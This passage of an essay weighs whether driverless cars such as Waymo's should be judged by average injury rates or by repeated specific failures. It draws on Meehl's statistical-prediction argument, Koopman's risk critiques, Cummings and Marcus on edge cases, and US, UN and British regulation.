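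Waymo said that braking had greatly reduced the speed of the impact and that this demonstrated the safety benefit of its system. Both this and the criticism can be correct. As an invented example, suppose a child appears 5 metres in front of a car that starts braking after 0.3 seconds, at 7 m/s². From 17 mph, the car hits her at about 10 mph. From 15 mph it hits her at about 4 mph, and from 12 mph it stops in time. A fast reaction can't fully make up for a speed that is too high for the view ahead. A detector cannot find a child who is hidden behind an SUV, so the planner has to allow for the possibility of a child before one is visible.

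Afterwards, a remote assistant called 911 and then directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. This was a better response than Cruise's in San Francisco, although NHTSA is investigating the response as well. The crash caused an injury, so it should be one of the seven pedestrian crashes in Waymo's record. The 93% reduction would be the same whether the investigators find 17 mph reasonable or too fast.

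## Whether a good average is safe enough

Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but for months they kept passing stopped school buses. People who accept both facts can still disagree about whether the cars are safe enough, because some judge them only by the number of people hurt, while others also consider how they behave in particular situations.

### The case for judging by averages

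*AI vs. Human Drivers*, a December 2025 post by the security technologist Schneier, quotes a neurosurgeon who wants driverless cars to spread quickly. More than 39,000 Americans had died in crashes the year before, and crashes are the second most common cause of death among children and young adults. Doctors end a clinical trial early if a treatment works so well that continuing to give other patients a placebo would be unethical, and the neurosurgeon thinks driverless cars call for a similar response.

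On this view, delaying safer cars leads to more deaths. Suppose cars that halve the death rate could take over a tenth of US driving. Each year of delay would then result in about 1,950 avoidable deaths (39,000 annual road deaths × 0.1 × 0.5), even though nobody could name the victims in advance. Human drivers also fail in particular situations. They drive drunk, fall asleep, and, in Austin alone, pass stopped school buses thousands of times a year. If a regulator keeps a safer car off the road because of one repeated failure, people who fail in many such ways will drive instead.

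Schneier also quotes a critic who says that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as the trials of automated vehicles. This comparison is weak, because the people who monitor a drug trial compare deaths among treated patients with deaths in the control group. A better objection is that pedestrians, unlike patients in a trial, have not agreed to take part. In conference slides, Koopman (2024) lists the risk that testing poses to vulnerable people as an ethical concern, and warns that companies impose real risks now for safety they only hope to achieve later.

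The best-known official version of the argument comes from Germany. In 2016 the transport minister appointed a commission that included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), concluded that a state may license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. If the balance is clearly positive, the commission held, unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to keep the technology off the road. It added that introducing the technology may even be an ethical duty.

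The commission did not say how much safer the cars must be. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that people expect a machine to fail 10 to 100 times less often than a person, but admit they have no deeper justification for these numbers. Germany had 3,046 road deaths in 2019, so even a hundredfold reduction would leave about 30 a year, compared with about four from lightning. Gottschalk and colleagues also estimate that direct proof for the perception software alone would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost more than €1 trillion. Crash counts from a working fleet cost far less, but they are available only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

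### Meehl's argument and Recht's reply

The psychologist Paul Meehl made a general case for averages in 1954. He asked whether experts or simple statistical formulas predict better when both have the same information and choose from a short list of outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend after release. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found, from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each prisoner one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five.

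Burgess also compared his formula with two prison psychiatrists. Of the men the formula classed as safe to release, 86% stayed out of trouble, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. Of those it classed as likely to reoffend, 51% did so, compared with 30% and 51%. The formula's advantage was sometimes tiny or absent, but it produced a prediction for every prisoner, while the psychiatrists classed some as uncertain. Later results were mostly similar. In a review of 136 comparisons published in 2000, formulas did clearly better in 46%, experts clearly better in fewer than 6%, and the rest were close.

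Experts often object that they deal with individuals, while statistics describe groups. In 1996, Grove and Meehl replied with a story in which a dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once and lets him choose between a six-chamber revolver with one bullet and another with five. Although there is no series of games to average over, any prisoner who wants to live will choose the revolver with one bullet. Someone who wants to survive a single taxi ride has the same reason to prefer the car with the lower crash rate, provided that the rate applies to that ride.

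That condition is often the difficult part, and Grove and Meehl discuss it with another example. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But experts also override formulas for much less certain reasons. When expert and formula agree, they score equally, so the expert can do better overall only by being right in most of the disagreements. Since experts usually don't do better overall, most of their overrides must be mistakes.

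Grove and Meehl accept that a few good overrides could be hidden among many careless ones. They also accept that facts too rare to be in any formula may together affect a sizable group of people, which is the same problem as the long tail. The broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because anyone can verify it and its effect is almost certain. A school bus with its stop arm out is similar, because the arm is visible and the law requires drivers to wait. Someone who accepts Meehl's argument can therefore still demand a fixed rule for stopped school buses, although the rule will work only if the software recognises the arm.

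Recht thinks the way Meehl's contest is scored decides the winner in advance. Once both sides agree to judge predictions by their average score, the best prediction for each person depends only on the rate at which the outcome occurs among people with the same recorded data. If the score is squared error, for example, the best prediction is that rate. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, because the choice of metric determines the best method. Choosing the average also means deciding that unrecorded benefits don't count and that the effect on one person matters only as part of a total.

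This explains why a perfect statistical rule would win, but Burgess's formula was far from perfect, and the psychiatrists could have beaten it. The studies therefore show something that doesn't follow from the definition of success alone, though they show less about decisions. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that psychologists have compared predictions of illness, which is not enough to show that doctors should have to follow treatment guidelines. Similarly, a better detection score doesn't prove that a car drives more safely.

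Recht's criticism applies much less to crash counts than to detection scores. A death is a harm on any reasonable view, rather than a convenient substitute for something else, and the comparison would favor human drivers if they killed fewer people per mile. But someone still has to choose which harms to count. A table of injuries leaves out a blocked fire engine and a child who jumps clear of a car passing her bus. It also doesn't show who gains and who loses when the total falls.

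### What Koopman adds to the average

Koopman accepts that automated cars should cause less harm overall, but in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* he calls this "table stakes, not the final word". One reason is that a good average may not last, because a software update can introduce a serious fault. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Koopman and the law professor William Widen also argue that a car can reduce total risk and still shift risk onto vulnerable people, drive negligently or have an unreasonably dangerous feature.

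Engineers usually define risk as the probability of a loss combined with its severity. In another set of slides, Koopman (2024) extends the definition to patterns of losses and to how much the consequences matter to the people affected. Under the usual definition, ten unrelated minor crashes are as bad as ten minor crashes with the same cause. Koopman would treat the crashes with the same cause as worse, partly because a company that has seen the first few can expect more.

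His point about negligence comes from the way people judge human drivers. If somebody runs a red light and injures a cyclist, 30 years without an accident is no defence. One way to apply this to automated cars is to ask after each crash whether an attentive, sober driver would have avoided it. Under this test, a car's good record would not excuse a crash, but the company would not be at fault for one that no careful driver could have prevented.

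Some failures cause no crash. The blog post *A statistic is as a statistic does* connects Recht's argument with the preface to Koopman's book *Embodied AI Safety*, which mentions robotaxis that blocked fire engines and caused problems at emergency scenes. A car that delays an ambulance may cause a death without raising its crash rate.

In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman says that companies should first make a car acceptable and then optimise its safety or profit. It is hard to decide how many repeated failures are too many for a car to be acceptable, and how much a failure must matter to the people affected. If regulators set these limits without considering total harm, they could keep out a car that would save many lives.

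### When one group's injuries double

Suppose human drivers in a city of a million people injure 1,000 people a year, including 20 of its 2,000 road workers. Automated cars would halve the total, but they have trouble detecting reflective jackets and would injure 40 road workers a year. The city could also keep automated cars off streets with road works and leave those streets to human drivers. Assume that all the injuries to road workers happen on these streets, along with a tenth of the injuries to everyone else:

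| | Human drivers only | Automated cars everywhere | Automated cars except near road works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road workers injured | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Other people injured | 980 | 460 | 512 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 532 |

Someone who judges by averages would choose automated cars everywhere. Going back to human drivers would prevent injuries to 20 road workers but injure 520 other people, and it is hard to explain to those 520 why their injuries count for less.

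Koopman would object that a road worker's yearly risk has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50 so that other people can be safer. The cause is known and the next injury is predictable. If $R_g$ is the risk to group $g$ from automated cars and $H_g$ its risk from human drivers, one way to write his position is

$$\text{minimise the total harm, subject to } R_g \le H_g \text{ for each vulnerable group}$$

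The plan in the last column meets this condition and prevents 468 injuries. Compared with automated cars everywhere, it results in 20 fewer injuries among road workers and 52 more among other people. Both sides would prefer this plan to human drivers only, although someone who judges by averages would still choose automated cars everywhere. If the city could not keep automated cars away from road works, the condition would rule them out altogether. The city would then have only human drivers, and 500 more injuries a year than with automated cars everywhere.

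The German commission's report supports both sides. It says that automated cars everywhere would have a positive balance of risks, but also that protecting individuals takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations and that nobody may offset one victim against another. It accepts programming that minimises the number of victims if this reduces the risk to every road user equally. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which is in everybody's interest as long as nobody knows who will suffer the side effects, whereas the road workers in the example do know who would be harmed. The commission was discussing how to program cars for unavoidable crashes, so applying its reasoning to licensing extends it to a different question.

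Koopman's condition can't apply to every possible group, because some small groups will do worse by chance. If automated cars halved everyone's risk, a group that used to have one injury a year would still have a 9% chance of two or more in a given year. Among 1,000 such groups, injuries would at least double in about 90. A regulator therefore needs a reason to single out a group, such as a known fault or a doubling too large to be chance, as with the 40 road workers.

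The regulator also needs to know how often each group encounters the cars. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo noted in 2026 that public crash reports lack even the number of miles driven. Nobody can calculate a separate injury rate for road workers from these reports.

### Whether unusual cases need reasoning

Cummings and Marcus make a different criticism, that systems which learn statistical patterns lack the reasoning unusual situations require. If they are right, collecting more examples will not be enough.

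In 2021, Cummings divided driving into four levels. Staying in a lane takes skill, stopping at a stop sign takes a rule, recognising a stop sign behind leaves takes knowledge, and dealing with several contradictory signs takes expertise. She thought machine learning could manage the first level but not the uncertainty of the higher ones. Her example was a driverless shuttle that met a truck slowly backing up. The truck driver expected the shuttle to back up too, but the shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse, so the two collided. Cummings wrote that these systems would not be able to handle such negotiation for the foreseeable future.

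Cummings returned to the subject in 2023 in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, after working for the US road safety regulator. A Cruise robotaxi had stopped halfway through a left turn because it predicted that an oncoming car would turn, but that car was going too fast to turn and hit it. Another Cruise car hit an articulated bus because its software estimated where the back of the bus was from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected correct lidar data. She wanted stronger regulation but said it would be irresponsible to call for a ban or a pause.

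In August 2023, days after California allowed Cruise and Waymo to operate around the clock in San Francisco, Marcus wrote in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* that nobody had solved the problem of edge cases. He repeated an example from an interview he gave in 2016. A person who has rarely seen a parade can still work out that they should stop and wait, while the crowd may just confuse a car. He said there were no truly self-driving cars yet, because every one had a safety driver or a person who could help remotely. He wrote that expanding the service without solving edge cases was an accident waiting to happen.

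This was a good prediction about Cruise. Less than two months later, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and the company lost its driverless permit. Waymo has had far fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, which is harder to reconcile with the pessimists' forecasts. Cummings had also written that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, while Waymo reports about half as many with injuries. Her figure is a poor description of Waymo today, although the two are not directly comparable because hers covered several companies and included crashes without injuries.

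Another forecast has had similarly mixed results. A former founder of a pedestrian-prediction company wrote *What Waymo's NHTSA investigation says about how far along autonomous cars are* in about May 2024. It argued that machine learning does not work in situations absent from its training data. The founder expected robotaxis to remain a development project and thought any test of them as a business was far off. Two years later Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week. But the founder had also named construction zones as an especially difficult problem, and in 2026 Waymo recalled its software because of them.

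The best reply to Waymo's record is that it doesn't show the cars can reason. Waymo limits where they drive and has remote staff to help them, so the record also depends on those limits and staff. Much of the improvement may come from the cars never being drunk, tired or distracted, which requires no judgement about strange situations. Cummings and Marcus could therefore be right about reasoning and still have underestimated how safely a car can drive without much of it.

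Cummings's description of machine learning may also be out of date. It concerned the vision networks of 2021, which learned from labelled images, and some newer models learn from text and images about much more than driving. A direct test would measure how often a car fails in situations missing from its training data, with and without remote help. Crash totals don't isolate those failures because they also cover millions of miles of ordinary driving.

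### What the law requires

US federal law has no test of average safety for automated cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and must recall any with a safety-related defect. The statute defines motor vehicle safety partly as protection against "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance. In *United States v. General Motors*, a 1975 case about pickup truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation. That number must be more than negligible, but it need not be a large share of the vehicles.

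The US standard therefore applies to one kind of failure at a time. A carmaker can't defend a dangerous wheel by pointing out that its trucks have excellent brakes. Koopman cites Tesla's 2023 recall of its driver-assistance software, which followed an investigation of 956 crashes with 29 deaths. The school-bus recall fits the same standard, although Waymo reported no collisions and had a much better crash rate than human drivers.

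United Nations rules, which many countries outside the US apply, focus more on individual situations. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For a vehicle cutting in, guidance in the regulation describes a careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If this driver could avoid the crash, the system should avoid it too, whatever its record elsewhere. The UN forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving that would require manufacturers to present a documented safety case and report on how their vehicles perform in use.

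Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to drive itself to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The second condition would cover illegal passes that hurt nobody, but it would limit the rate of violations rather than ban them all. The Act also requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

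The goal of making the roads safer overall is close to the German positive balance of risks. The careful and competent driver standard comes from criminal law, where courts use a similar test to judge how one person drove on one occasion. The 2024 Act applies it to a level of safety, which is closer to an average, but the benchmark is a better driver than the average one. Suppose, for illustration, that drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles and cause 30% of crashes. Sober drivers then have a crash rate 29% below the overall average (0.70/0.98 ≈ 0.71). A car with a crash rate 20% below the average would make the roads safer, but it would still crash more often than a sober driver.
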